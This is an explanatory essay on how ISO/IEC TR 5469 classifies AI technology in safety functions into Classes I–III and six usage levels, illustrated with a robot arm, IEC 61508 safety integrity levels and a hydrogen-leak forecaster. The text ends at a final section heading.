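# Class I, II and III: how ISO/IEC TR 5469 classifies AI for safety functions, and when a safe state can be reached

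## What are safety functions and safe states, and why does AI trouble the standards for them?

Functional safety is the part of the safety of a machine, plant or vehicle that depends on protective systems working correctly. Examples of such systems are a light curtain that stops a press when a hand breaks the beam and a shutdown system that closes a valve when the pressure in a tank runs too high. A thick wall around the tank also protects people, but engineers don't count it as functional safety because it doesn't detect or respond to anything. The field's base standard is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in 1998 and revised in 2010. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, covers protective systems that contain artificial intelligence, which IEC 61508 hardly addresses. It sorts AI technology into three classes by how far existing functional-safety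 standards, or methods added to them, can show that the technology is fit for use in such a system.

### The vocabulary, on one machine

A robot arm lifts castings from a pallet onto a conveyor, and workers sometimes walk up to it. A laser scanner near the floor sweeps the area around the arm, and when anything enters that area, a small controller stops the drives.

The arm is the *equipment under control*. The IEC defines this as any "equipment, machinery, apparatus or plant" used for manufacturing, transport, medicine or other activities, so it could also be a train or a chemical works. The scanner and its controller are not part of it. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, explains that engineers first define the equipment, then study its dangers, and only then add protection. The program that steers the arm through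 its daily work is also separate from this equipment and is called the control system.

A *hazard* is a "potential source of harm", here the moving mass of the arm and casting. A *hazardous event* is an "event that may result in harm", here a person standing within reach while the arm is moving. People outside the field tend to confuse the two. Lundteigen explains the difference with a washing machine. The rotating drum and the water are the hazards, and the door opening mid-cycle is the hazardous event.

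The scanner, controller and drives together perform a *safety function*, which the IEC defines as a function that should "achieve or maintain a safe state" for the equipment, "in respect of a specific hazardous event". Stopping the arm addresses the event "person within reach", but not a casting slipping from the gripper, which is a different event and needs its own function. These definitions come from IEC 61508-4, the vocabulary part of the standard, and TR 5469 repeats them. The full text of TR 5469 is publicly available in an unaltered national edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

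A *safe state* is a state of the equipment in which safety is achieved. Safety means freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so a safe state can still carry some risk. For the arm, the safe state is standstill with no torque on the motors. The arm takes a moment to reach this state. A Schneider Electric guide to the terms describes a stop function that slows the motor within set limits and removes the torque only once the speed has fallen far enough.

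The safe state in this sense is a state of the arm, not of the scanner or the software. The three AI classes grade the technology inside the safety function, whereas whether the arm can stop in time is a question about the arm.

Some safety functions never stop the equipment. Fowler (2022), in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, distinguishes protection systems, which put the equipment into a safer state even if that interrupts its work, from safety-related control systems, which keep it safe while it works. The arm's scanner is a protection system, while railway signalling is closer to a control system.

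### How dependable a safety function must be

Safety functions can fail, so the IEC grades how dependable they must be in four *safety integrity levels* (SILs), with SIL 4 the most demanding. Each level permits a certain range of failure, which is measured differently depending on how often the function has to act. According to Lundteigen, a function is usually considered to be in low-demand mode if it is needed less than once a year on average, and in high-demand mode if it is needed once a year or more. In continuous mode, the function runs all the time as part of normal operation.

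| SIL | Low demand: average probability of a dangerous failure on demand | High demand or continuous: average frequency of dangerous failures per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | at least 10⁻⁵, below 10⁻⁴ | at least 10⁻⁹, below 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | at least 10⁻⁴, below 10⁻³ | at least 10⁻⁸, below 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | at least 10⁻³, below 10⁻² | at least 10⁻⁷, below 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | at least 10⁻², below 10⁻¹ | at least 10⁻⁶, below 10⁻⁵ |

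Lundteigen gives an example for the low-demand column. A function with a failure probability of 5 × 10⁻³ is in the SIL 2 band and may fail at most once in 200 demands. If the demand comes once a year, the hazardous event occurs about once in 200 years. The robot arm belongs in the other column because workers approach it every day. There, SIL 2 would mean fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours, or roughly 114 years of continuous operation. SIL 4 is so strict that some industries rule it out as unrealistic, though many railway signalling functions are rated SIL 4.

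A SIL applies to a safety function. Fowler points out, citing the IEC's notes, that a SIL is not a property of a component, and that a "SIL 2 scanner" is shorthand for a scanner that can support functions up to SIL 2.

Fowler has a further complaint, about engineers who count failures and forget to ask what the function would achieve if it never failed. He writes the risk reduction that a function really delivers as

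actual reduction = maximum reduction − loss − corruption

where the maximum is what a flawless function would achieve, loss is what goes missing when the function fails to act, and corruption is new risk from acting wrongly. In the arm's case, loss is a stop that does not come. Corruption would be a false "all clear" that restarts the arm with someone beside it. And even the maximum falls short of perfect protection, because a scanner that sweeps at ankle height will not detect a person leaning in from a platform above. No tally of failures brings that shortfall to light. It becomes a large one once a neural network does the detecting.

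### Random failures, systematic failures and the life cycle

Hardware wears out. A relay contact welds shut or a capacitor dries up, and nobody can predict when, but across thousands of relays the failure rate is fairly steady and engineers can measure it. The table above suits these *random hardware failures* very well. The standard remedies are spare channels and frequent self-tests.

A *systematic failure* has a definite cause in the design, manufacture or procedures, and only a change to these removes it. Suppose an engineer computed the scanner's protective distance for an empty gripper, but the loaded arm needs another 20 centimetres to stop. Every arm of that model has the fault. Adding a second identical scanner doesn't help, because it uses the same distance. The failure appears only when someone approaches while the loaded arm is moving.

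Software does not wear out, so all of its failures are systematic. This worried people when programmable controllers began to replace hardwired relays in industry in the 1980s. Lundteigen lists the objections of the time: engineers found software less transparent and harder to verify, its faults could stay hidden for years until particular conditions triggered them, later changes could introduce new faults, and there was no agreed method for developing it.

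Testing alone is an impractical way to show that a function meets SIL 3. Showing with 95% confidence that it stays under the SIL 3 ceiling of 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour takes about 30 million hours of testing without a dangerous failure, or some 3,400 years on one machine. A thousand machines in parallel would cut that to under three and a half years, provided that the test conditions match real use and the software doesn't change in the meantime.

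So the case that software is safe rests mainly on how people developed it. IEC 61508 sets out a safety life cycle of 16 phases, from the first concept through hazard analysis, specification, design and validation to operation, modification and decommissioning. At each step engineers write down what the system must do, build to that specification, and check the result against it. The SIL determines how strict this process must be. Lundteigen gives this as the reason for having SILs as well as failure probabilities, since a probability is useful in reliability calculations but gives engineers little guidance on writing or reviewing a program, and leaves out some kinds of failure. The evidence from the process is indirect, because a disciplined process makes faults rarer without proving that none remain. The profession accepts it because direct proof isn't achievable.

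### What changes when the behaviour comes from data

The scanner on the robot arm stops production even for a stray pallet. To avoid these unnecessary stops, a manufacturer might replace it with a camera and a neural network trained to detect people, so that the arm stops only for them.

This is ordinary engineering, but it removes the written specification on which the life cycle depends. For the scanner, an engineer could write the requirement in one line: stop if any object wider than a set number of millimetres comes within a set number of metres. Engineers can derive tests from that line, and a reviewer can trace each piece of code back to it. For the network, the requirement is "stop if there is a person", and no one can write out in full what a person looks like in pixels, whether crouching, half hidden by a pillar, or carrying a sheet of plywood. The training images stand in for the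 missing specification. If they include no one carrying a sheet of plywood, the specification has a gap that no reviewer will find by reading it.

TR 5469 lists the lack of a prior specification and the limits of test coverage among the main problems of verifying AI. The second problem follows largely from the first. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, can take 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ different values, a number with about 24,000 digits. Ordinary programs also have enormous input spaces, but their specifications let a tester divide the inputs into groups that the program should treat alike and try a few from each. The tester can also inspect the code if doubt remains. With a trained network, the tester can't assume that similar inputs will be treated alike, because two images that look the same to a person can produce different outputs.

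Not all AI is in this position. The text that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted distinguishes models by whether they are based on a known scientific relationship. A model that predicts the arm's stopping distance from its speed and load is based on mechanics, so engineers can check it for completeness against the physics. There is no comparable theory of what people look like on a factory floor. Models without such a theory may be neither transparent nor complete, and it is hard to show that they meet functional-safety requirements.

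The network's failure to detect the worker with the plywood fits the definition of a systematic failure. No part broke, and a network with fixed weights and deterministic arithmetic will miss the same image every time. Only retraining or redesign will fix that. The known measures against systematic failures suit software that people write from a specification, and code review does not find a bad weight among millions. TR 5469 therefore extends the catalogue of measures instead of discarding it. One can also describe the miss as what Fowler calls a lower maximum, because the network did exactly what its training made it do and that was not good enough. A separate automotive standard, ISO 21448, covers performance limits of this type.

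The objections to software in the 1980s were much like those engineers now raise against neural networks. The profession did find a way to use software safely, which is some reason for optimism. But it did so by writing better specifications and checking software against them more strictly. Learning from data makes both difficult, so the precedent seems to me weaker than it first looks.

### Learning before use and learning in use

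With *offline learning*, which TR 5469 also calls static, training ends before the system goes into service. Engineers freeze the network, test it and install it, so the network that stops the arm is the one they tested. If they later retrain it on new images, they can test the new version too.

In *online learning*, or dynamic learning, the system keeps learning in service, so its behaviour changes. If the arm's camera system adjusted itself week by week to its own corner of the factory, it would record thousands of pallets and very few people in awkward postures. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, repeated reinforcement can give common observations more weight and steer the function away from rare but real cases, which are often the ones a safety function exists for. Online learning also undermines the earlier verification, because the behaviour drifts away from what the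 engineers tested.

When engineers modify a system, IEC 61508 requires them to return to the appropriate earlier phase of the life cycle and redo the work from there. A system that learns online modifies itself continually without anyone repeating that work.

### Where TR 5469 comes from

The report comes from SC 42, the subcommittee for artificial intelligence in the joint technical committee (JTC 1) of the IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Egawa and Mariani (2022), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, describe how SC 42 developed it in liaison with the team that maintains IEC 61508. They expected publication in the summer of 2023, but it came in 2024. The report covers AI inside a safety function, like the camera on the arm, as well as conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment and AI tools that help engineers develop safety functions.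 Becker, Junginger and colleagues (2021), in *AI at work*, note that ISO's technical reports are informative, not normative, so a manufacturer can draw on TR 5469 but cannot cite it as requirements that a product has met. Binding text may be some way off, since the mature functional-safety standards did not deal with AI when the report appeared, and some of them prohibited it. The third edition of IEC 61508 is now in its final voting stage, and voting on its first part is listed to close on 13 November 2026. According to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), the scope of that part now includes a clarification on artificial intelligence, under the name "software technology class".

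## What puts an AI component in Class I, II or III?

The classes form one axis of a table in clause 6.2 of TR 5469. The other axis is the usage level, which grades how the component affects the safety function. In the text that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted, the class axis measures the "level of fulfilment of AI technology in satisfying the identified set of properties". A property is a quality that a safety-related system needs, such as robustness against small disturbances in the input. Engineers choose the properties case by case, from standards like IEC 61508 and its automotive counterpart ISO 26262, and from a list of AI-related properties in clause 8. They must therefore list the properties a component has to satisfy before they can class it, and the same neural network could be in different classes in two machines.

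### The three definitions

- Class I applies if engineers can develop and review the technology "using existing functional safety International Standards". This is the case, for example, when those standards already identify the properties and the methods for achieving them.
- Class II applies if the technology "cannot be fully developed and reviewed" in that way, but engineers can still identify "additional complementary requirements, methods and techniques" that bring the necessary risk reduction.
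- Class III applies if existing standards do not suffice and engineers also find it "not possible to satisfy the set of identified properties" by any other known method.

TR 5469 also draws the classification as a flowchart. Under the definitions, the engineer first checks whether existing functional-safety standards supply both the properties and the methods for achieving them. If they do, the technology is in Class I. If they don't, the engineer looks for further requirements, methods and techniques to close the gap. If the engineer finds enough of them, the technology is in Class II. Otherwise, it is in Class III. In Class II, existing standards still achieve some of the properties, and additional methods such as extra testing deal with the rest.

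The formula for the robot arm's stopping distance rests on mechanics, so engineers can specify, code and review it under IEC 61508, which puts it in Class I. The camera network lacks a written specification, so it falls outside Class I. It is in Class II if the team can find methods for the properties on its list, and in Class III if it cannot. TR 5469 works through two Class II systems but gives no example of Class III. A plausible candidate is a general-purpose model that receives the camera feed and has to judge whether the scene "looks safe". The team would struggle even to list the properties that such a judgement must satisfy.

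ISO/IEC TR 5469 is not quite consistent about Class III. In the definition, the team has a list of properties but cannot satisfy them. A page later, Class III components "lack known methods and techniques to identify a set of properties" that would reduce the risk enough, so the team has no usable list. Either problem keeps the component out of a safety function. A later clause on statistical evaluation is more puzzling. It offers statistics on a model's errors for the "justification for Class II and Class III AI technologies", although the table records no sufficient method for Class III. Perhaps the statistics are meant as a possible way to move a component out of Class III, or perhaps the wording is just loose.

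### How a learned model can reach Class I

Some AI can be in Class I, even though the existing standards hardly deal with AI, because TR 5469 defines AI technology very broadly. It defines it as technology for implementing an AI model, and an AI model as a "physical, mathematical or otherwise logical representation" of something such as a system or process. Linear functions and logical rules therefore count as well as neural networks.

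TR 5469 also separates the model, which is the structure that does the computing, from its parameters, which are the numbers it computes with. The structure of a person-detecting network contains almost no information about people or factories, and engineers can check its implementation under IEC 61508 like other software. That information is in the parameters, which account for most of the difficulty of checking the network.

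TR 5469 allows for Class I in three cases. In the first, engineers use what they know to set the parameters by hand, as they often can for a linear function, and the normal safety life cycle covers those parameters. In the second, an algorithm finds the parameters from data, and engineers then analyse and verify the result. In the third, engineers extract a relationship from a learned model, validate it as engineering knowledge, and develop a new system from it.

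A small example shows what it means to analyse a learned model. It comes from Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, who work for Siemens Mobility and the inspection company TÜV Rheinland. They consider a system that sorts objects into two groups by a single measured number. On the robot arm, such a system could tell from the motor current whether the gripper is loaded, which the controller needs to know because the loaded arm takes longer to stop. Suppose that the current follows a normal distribution in both conditions, with mean m_E and spread σ_E for the empty gripper and m_L and σ_L for the loaded one. The rule is "empty" if the current is at most z, and "loaded" if it is higher. With Φ as the cumulative normal distribution, the two error probabilities are

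α = 1 − Φ((z − m_E)/σ_E), an empty gripper taken for a loaded one

β = Φ((z − m_L)/σ_L), a loaded gripper taken for an empty one

Only β, the error of treating a loaded gripper as empty, is dangerous. With means of 10 and 13 amperes, a spread of 0.5 amperes in both conditions and a threshold of 11.5 amperes, each error has a probability of 0.00135, or about 1 in 740. Lowering the threshold to 11 amperes reduces the probability of the dangerous error to about 1 in 31,600. The arm then treats an empty gripper as loaded about 1 in 44 times, which slows it somewhat but harms nobody.

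The system has learned its means and spreads from samples, but an engineer can still calculate how often it will err and choose the threshold accordingly. Braband and Schäbe call the example academic because it assumes that the distributions are normal, which a practical application would have to justify. The samples also leave the means and spreads somewhat uncertain, so an assessor needs confidence bounds on the error rates.

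Few useful models are this simple. Even decision trees, often considered readable, "quickly reach a complexity that defies understanding" in real applications, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards text. Engineers can visualise what the middle layers of a deep network respond to, but these pictures alone aren't enough to show that the network behaves safely, because unexplained processes in other layers can invalidate the explanation. TR 5469 treats a completely explainable network as a theoretical route to Class I. For a network that processes camera images and has millions of weights, the realistic aim is Class II.

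### One component, several classes

The person detector on the arm is a trained model that runs on a processor through several layers of software. TR 5469 calls these parts *technology elements* and classifies each separately. C++ libraries under a neural network fall in Class I because they can be systematically reviewed under IEC 61508-3, the software part of the standard. A deep-learning model on top of them is "more likely" to be in Class II or III. Egawa and Mariani's slides on the 2022 draft stack the elements from the application at the top to the hardware at the bottom, with existing standards applying more fully to the lower elements.

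| Element | Example | Treatment in TR 5469 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Application graph | a plan of connected modules in the Robot Operating System | AI-related properties |
| Machine-learning model | the trained person detector | AI-related properties; Class II or III more likely for deep learning |
| Graph compiler, for running the model | TensorRT | existing concepts for the translation into executable code |
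| Libraries | CUDA C++ | Class I, given systematic review |
| Executable machine code | code for an x86/64 processor | existing standards |
| Hardware | processors, graphics chips | existing standards, including those for random failures |

IEC 61508-3 contains tables of techniques for each step of software development, from writing the requirements to modifying the finished program. Annex A of TR 5469 goes through 19 of these tables and comments on how each technique applies to AI. For most techniques, including interface testing, fault trees, and the analysis of what a change will affect, the comment is simply that they apply to AI elements as well.

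Annex A distinguishes elements that stay the same across applications, such as the libraries, from elements specific to one application, mainly the models. Rules on coding style, programming languages and the use of pointers suit the libraries but are "very difficult" to apply to the models, because models consist of trained weights rather than written code.

Test coverage can be measured for a neural network, but it gives the engineer very little information. IEC 61508-3 lists tests that execute every statement and every branch of a program. In ordinary code, different inputs take different paths, so full coverage means that the tests have run each path segment at least once. A neural network typically has no branching statements. It applies the same multiplications and additions to every image, so a single photograph of an empty factory can bring coverage close to 100 percent, even though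 the network has not been tested on an image of a person. Annex A notes that the measure is less expressive than in traditional code and that covering the input space can be difficult.

Annex A limits the size of software modules by numbers such as nodes, connections or layers instead of lines of code. Formal proof works for portions of the code but hardly for a whole AI system, because the code is too big. For tools, much depends on when engineers use them. Training frameworks such as TensorFlow are hard to certify because they are off-the-shelf software. TensorRT turns the trained model into the engine that runs on the machine, and Annex A describes it as certified. Annex A also rejects "stateless" design, in which software keeps no memory between runs, as inappropriate for AI elements. This is hard to follow, because many image networks process each picture without any memory of the last.

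Annex A acknowledges that a goal such as detecting every pedestrian is hard to specify fully, since the definition would have to include cases such as a person in a wheelchair. But it points to standards for safety sensors, such as IEC 61496, that break person detection into measurable functions. For instance, a certain number of pixels must return a value within a stated tolerance, regardless of the software that produces it. A camera maker can write down and test such a requirement. This is a start, although it specifies the measurement better than the recognition of a person.

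Annex A often marks techniques as "applicable", but a note limits the annex to Class I elements, so the comment does not show that a technique works for neural networks. This is consistent with clause 9, which describes many existing test techniques as inefficient or even ineffective for data-driven AI. For example, Annex A marks partition testing, which tries a few inputs from each group, as applicable. It works for the library that multiplies the numbers, but the tester cannot rely on it for the detector.

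TR 5469 states no rule for combining the classes of the elements into a class for the whole component. It requires only that the safety considerations include all the elements, old and new. A natural inference is that a cautious assessor would probably give the component the class of its worst element, since the arm stops for a person only if the hardware, libraries and model all work.

The two worked examples in Annex B each narrow the scope to part of the system, and both assign Class II. In the first, a warehouse robot's cameras feed a neural network that produces an image of distances. Conventional software turns this into a three-dimensional view, checks whether anything is too close, and stops the motor if so. The example excludes the conventional parts, because existing standards suffice for validating them, and assigns Class II to the AI technology in the remaining part, which consists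 of the network and its distance image. The second example, a car, covers only the camera, the network that interprets its pictures, and the monitors around it.

An AI component's class depends on where someone draws the component's boundary. A supplier could truthfully advertise a Class I software package for running neural networks, and a buyer could wrongly conclude that a detector running on it is also in Class I. The shorthand "SIL 2 scanner" can lead to the same mistake.

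### What IEC 61508-3 itself contains on AI

Class I applies only if existing standards allow the technology, and an entry in IEC 61508-3 seems to rule this out. Table A.2 of that standard rates software architecture techniques at each SIL. Entry 5 is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", and entry 6 is dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system rearranges itself while running. Braband and Schäbe report that both are rated NR, for "not recommended", at SIL 2, 3 and 4.

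Sovrano and Masetti (2022), in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act*, read entry 5 as a judgement on AI in general. They write that the standard clearly advises against AI at SIL 2 and above, and cite its reasoning that AI may make several properties harder to achieve, including correctness against the specification, predictable behaviour and a testable design. They think this practically forbids AI in much critical infrastructure, and they find the standards for railway software and machinery just as rigid.

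Braband and Schäbe read the entry more narrowly. They quote IEC 61508-7, a companion part that describes the techniques, according to which AI-based systems may support fault forecasting, fault correction, maintenance and supervision. The entry therefore concerns AI that responds to faults in a control system. Correcting faults this way would make the control system unpredictable, which explains the poor rating. A network that recognises people is part of the system's normal function and doesn't react to faults.

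The text better supports the narrow reading. The neighbouring entries in Table A.2 include fault detection, error-detecting codes, recovery to an earlier state and graceful degradation, so AI appears in a list of ways to cope with faults. Sovrano and Masetti themselves regard ISO 26262 as open to AI because it doesn't mention the subject. If entry 5 covers only fault correction, IEC 61508-3 doesn't mention AI that performs a safety function either.

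However, the reasons that Sovrano and Masetti list still apply. Predictability is just as hard to show for a person detector as for an AI system that corrects faults. Braband and Schäbe accept this, and hold that the standard requires a predictable system but that an AI system can meet this requirement only statistically. In their view, its errors should therefore count towards the dangerous failures that the SIL permits, whereas the standard normally treats software failures as systematic and doesn't count them. They propose analysing the model and then treating it as a normal mathematical model with probabilistic behaviour. TR 5469 describes a typical assessment in almost the same words.

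The choice of reading affects which components can be in Class I. The small system that detects whether a gripper is loaded could be in Class I at SIL 2 on the narrow reading, but not on the broad one, because the existing standard would then advise against using it, however well engineers understood it. The routes into Class I in TR 5469 make much more sense on the narrow reading. Annex A records that entries 5 and 6 are under review for future editions of IEC 61508-3, in line with the work of the committee behind TR 5469.

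### An objection to the class criterion

The criterion drew criticism while TR 5469 was still a draft. André Steimers and Thomas Bömer, of the German accident insurers' Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, discuss it in *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, a 2022 article for KAN, the German commission that looks after occupational safety in standardization. They object that the class depends only on compliance with existing or future functional-safety standards, even though the report is about the failure of current standards to address AI. They write that the features of the technology "play no role whatsoever". They would prefer to start from section 8 of the draft, which describes the characteristics of AI systems and the resulting risks. For example, a deep-learning system is too complex for anyone to describe in full, regardless of what the standards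 contain.

The claim about features is too strong when compared with the published text. ISO and IEC put the final draft to the vote between October and December 2023, so the wording may have changed after the article. In the published version, the class measures how far the technology satisfies a set of properties, many of which come from clause 8, the part that Steimers and Bömer preferred. The worked examples start from properties such as interpretability, robustness and the effect of a difference between training and operating conditions. An opaque network is harder to interpret, so its opacity indirectly affects its class.

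The complaint about using existing standards to define the classes is more convincing, because Class I ends where those standards end, and committees drew that line without AI in mind. A component's class also depends on when someone assesses it. TR 5469 describes the lack of methods for Class III as the situation "at the time of publication", which was January 2024. A new test method could move a network from Class III to Class II, and a new edition of IEC 61508 with rules for neural networks could then move it to Class I, even if the network itself stayed the same. Two networks in Class II can also differ greatly in how well people understand them.

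An assessor has to decide whether a manufacturer can demonstrate safety today, so it is reasonable for the class to change as methods improve. But the class is a poor guide for an engineer who wants to compare the inherent risks of two technologies. A scale based on features like complexity, as Steimers and Bömer suggest, would be more stable. However, someone would have to decide how much complexity puts a system in a higher class, and clause 8 contains no thresholds for that.

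### How firm the scheme is

TR 5469 calls the scheme "an example" intended to provide insight. A technical report is not binding, so another team could classify AI technology differently.

Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, designed a system that forecasts how leaking hydrogen will spread during ship refuelling. Operators can use the forecast to act early, while a conventional emergency shutdown works independently of it. Because the AI is separate from the safety function, the researchers assign it to usage level D, where TR 5469's table lists the same existing risk-reduction concepts for all three classes, so the class makes no difference to their design. They regard TR 5469 as an initial guide that lacks recommendations in some areas.

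Their summary of the classes also blurs the definition of Class III. It describes Class III as AI that engineers cannot develop and review with existing *techniques*, whereas TR 5469 refers to existing *standards* and adds the lack of suitable methods as a separate condition. The difference affects classification because a technique can exist for years before it enters a standard, and technology that depends on such a technique belongs in Class II.

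A technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is to follow the report. According to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Requirements*, the committee first planned a single document and closed that project on 6 May 2024. It registered three parts in its place the same day. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* is to contain requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples of application. Part 3 has since reached the committee draft stage, and voting and comments on the draft closed on 11 April 2026. ISO/IEC's public records show no dated stage for Parts 1 and 2 after their registration in May 2024, but Flehmig and colleagues, writing in October 2026, cite the whole specification as a committee draft.

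It is not yet clear whether TS 22440 will keep the three classes. DIN, the German standards body, says on its project page *Artificial intelligence* that Part 1 covers terminology, properties, risk factors, processes, methods, techniques and architectures, for use with the applicable functional-safety standards. BSI, the British standards body, gives nearly the same list for Part 3. Neither description mentions classes.

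Even if the classes survive, the new specification could make the boundary between Class I and Class II less clear. If Part 1 sets requirements that a person-detecting network can fully meet, a strict reading would still leave the network in Class II, with the specification as one of its additional methods. The definition of Class I refers to existing "International Standards", and a technical specification is a different kind of ISO document. Many engineers would presumably find that reading pedantic and put the network in Class I.

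ISO's road-vehicle committee has its own document on safety and AI in road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800. Its contents list includes a section on applying the ISO 26262 series to the development of AI systems (ISO, 2024). This is close to the question behind Class I, which is how far an existing standard can be applied. But this overlap doesn't show that ISO/PAS 8800 uses the classes, so a carmaker that follows it should not assume that its results translate into Class I, II or III.

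## How does the way a component is used change what is asked of it?

The same trained network could stop the robot arm, warn a maintenance crew about a dirty lens, or count castings for the stock list. Someone may lose a hand if it makes a mistake in stopping the arm, while a mistake in counting castings makes the inventory wrong. The six usage levels, which form the second axis of the table in TR 5469, account for this difference.

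### The six levels

Levels A1 and A2 are for AI inside the safety-relevant system, B1 and B2 for AI that engineers use only while developing that system, and C and D for AI outside the safety function. Automated decision-making is possible at A1 and B1 but not at A2 and B2. C and D differ in whether the AI can still influence the safety function.

| Level | Place of the AI technology | Example on the robot arm |
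| --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | in the safety-relevant system, automated decisions possible | a camera network detects a person and stops the arm |
| A2 | in the safety-relevant system, no automated decisions | a model monitors the scanner's signals and reports a dirty lens |
| B1 | in development only, automated decisions by the resulting function possible | a code generator writes the program that stops the arm |
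| B2 | in development only, no automated decisions by the function | an assistant proposes test cases, which engineers review |
| C | outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | a path planner keeps the arm away from the walkway, so the scanner has to stop it less often |
| D | outside the safety function, with no effect on it | a counting program runs on the same computer behind a software barrier |

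TR 5469 itself gives only brief examples: diagnostics for A2, an offline support tool for both B levels, and a "sandbox" or "hypervisor" for D. Sandboxes and hypervisors are software that confines a program so that it can't interfere with other programs. The worked examples of the warehouse robot and the car are both at A1.

A component at level A2 can still affect which SIL band a safety function falls in. Suppose that the scanner's electronics fail dangerously 2 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour, which is in the SIL 1 band, and that a diagnostic model should catch 90% of these failures in time for someone to halt the arm. The remaining 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour would be in the SIL 2 band. If the model catches only 40%, the rate is 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, back in the SIL 1 band, even though the model makes no decisions about the arm. According to a note in TR 5469, the evaluation can change depending on whether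 the diagnostic is critical or one minor contributor among many. The note doesn't specify a level for a critical diagnostic. If the controller stops the arm whenever the model reports a fault, A1 seems the safer choice.

The line between B1 and B2 is harder to draw. It depends on whether "automated decision-making of the function" is possible, and "the function" apparently means the one that engineers build with the tool. On that reading, a generator that writes the arm's stop program is at B1, because the finished program makes decisions automatically. An assistant that proposes test cases doesn't build a function, so B2 is only the nearest fit. It can still contribute to an accident, because if it never proposes a test with a loaded gripper, the arm may be delivered with a wrong stopping distance. This problem is older than AI, and TR 5469 refers to IEC 61508-3 and ISO 26262-8 for ways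 to judge a tool by the harm its errors could do in the final product.

Level C covers AI with an indirect effect. TR 5469 gives the example of a technique that "increases or decreases the demand rate placed on a safety system". The demand rate is how often the safety function has to act. According to a note, level C also includes AI that clearly provides extra risk reduction and whose failure is not critical to the level of acceptable risk. At level D, "sufficient segregation and behaviour control" must ensure that the AI has no effect at all.

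Engineers can change a component's level by redesigning the system around it. TR 5469 suggests this for AI that they cannot test properly because there are no reliable correct answers to test it against, as may happen with systems that learn by trial and error. Separating the risks from the AI's influence effectively converts it to level C. On the arm, this would mean leaving the learned system to plan movements and having the laser scanner handle stopping again.

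### What each pairing of class and level calls for

In the table, TR 5469 pairs each usage level with each class, and the result is simpler than 18 combinations suggest.

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1, A2, B1, B2, C | risk-reduction concepts of existing functional-safety standards | an appropriate set of requirements, from existing standards and additional methods | no appropriate properties and methods known at publication |
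| D | risk-reduction concepts of existing standards | the same | the same |

For Class II, the cells from A1 to C all contain the same phrase, "appropriate set of requirements". The team has to work out these requirements itself from the existing standards and the later clauses of TR 5469 on properties, testing, architecture and process. TR 5469 says that the effectiveness of the additional methods differs between applications and usage levels, but the table doesn't show how much more a team must do at A1 than at C. In the table, the step from C to D matters most.

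Class III has no permitted use from A1 to C because an AI error at any of these levels can affect the safety function. The error acts directly at A1, through the code that the tool wrote at B1, and through the demand rate at C. Using AI at these levels therefore requires showing that such errors are rare or harmless enough, and Class III by definition covers AI for which nobody knows how to show this.

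That reasoning is weakest at level C. If a component's failure isn't critical to the acceptable risk, it is odd to exclude the component because nobody can assess it. A team could assume the worst case, such as the path planner steering the arm towards the walkway all day, and check whether the scanner is still dependable enough. If it is, the team has bounded the risk without understanding the planner. The table doesn't allow for this argument. One defence of the exclusion is that the worst case is often hard to define, especially when the AI influences people as well as machines.

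Level D is open to every class because the evidence there concerns the barrier between the component and the safety function, and that barrier is conventional engineering. If neither the output nor a crash of a chatbot on the arm's computer can disturb the stop function, nobody needs to predict what the chatbot will output. Engineers know how to check this, and IEC 61508-3 already lists separation between computers among its techniques. Level D is also the only level at which the table's notes allow learning in service.

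Level D is attractive because a team that reaches it can use any AI technology without additional methods. An assessor should therefore examine any claim to level D carefully.

### A hydrogen forecaster beside an emergency shutdown

Flehmig and colleagues make such a claim for their forecaster of hydrogen leaks. They consider a ship being fuelled with compressed hydrogen from the shore. A leak could fill the confined space around the tank connection. Hydrogen burns in air at concentrations from 4% to 75%, and people can't see or smell it. When the concentration reaches the lower flammability limit of 4%, an emergency shutdown system closes the valves and stops the pumps. This system has its own sensors and a conventional logic controller, and operators can also trigger it manually from the control room.

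A shutdown is expensive and disruptive, so operators would rather stop the build-up before it reaches the limit. Ordinary sensors show only the present concentration. Physical simulations can predict how the gas will spread, but a single run takes hours. The AI system takes seconds, and it works in two stages:

1. Seven small neural networks estimate the leak rate from the readings of 29 sensors during the first ten seconds of the leak. The system averages their estimates and then keeps the result fixed for the rest of the event.
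2. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty with every prediction, forecasts the concentration at any point in the space over a short period ahead.

The forecast appears on an advisory display. If the concentration is approaching the limit, the system recommends measures such as a lower fuelling rate, ventilation or water sprinklers, and the operator decides whether to take them. The AI receives a copy of the shutdown system's sensor readings but cannot trigger or block the shutdown.

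The researchers had data from 22 experiments and 10 simulations in a channel 5.8 metres long. On test leaks the models had not seen, the forecast's average error was 1.8 percentage points of hydrogen when the second stage received the true leak rate, and 2.5 points when it received the estimated rate, which is all a real operator would have. The sensors are accurate to about 1 point, so Flehmig and colleagues regard the performance as acceptable. But 2.5 points is more than half of the 4% limit that the operator cares about. The average includes readings far above the limit, so errors near 4% may well be smaller.

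The errors for large leaks are more worrying. Few of the data came from leaks above 0.8 grams per second, and above 1.0 the networks severely underestimated the leak rate. The forecast concentration is then also too low, so the system understates the danger of the largest leaks. Flehmig and colleagues give this as a reason for keeping the AI advisory. They call the system a proof of concept, and the components that should check its inputs and monitor its behaviour still need a concrete implementation.

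### Does the forecaster belong at level D or level C?

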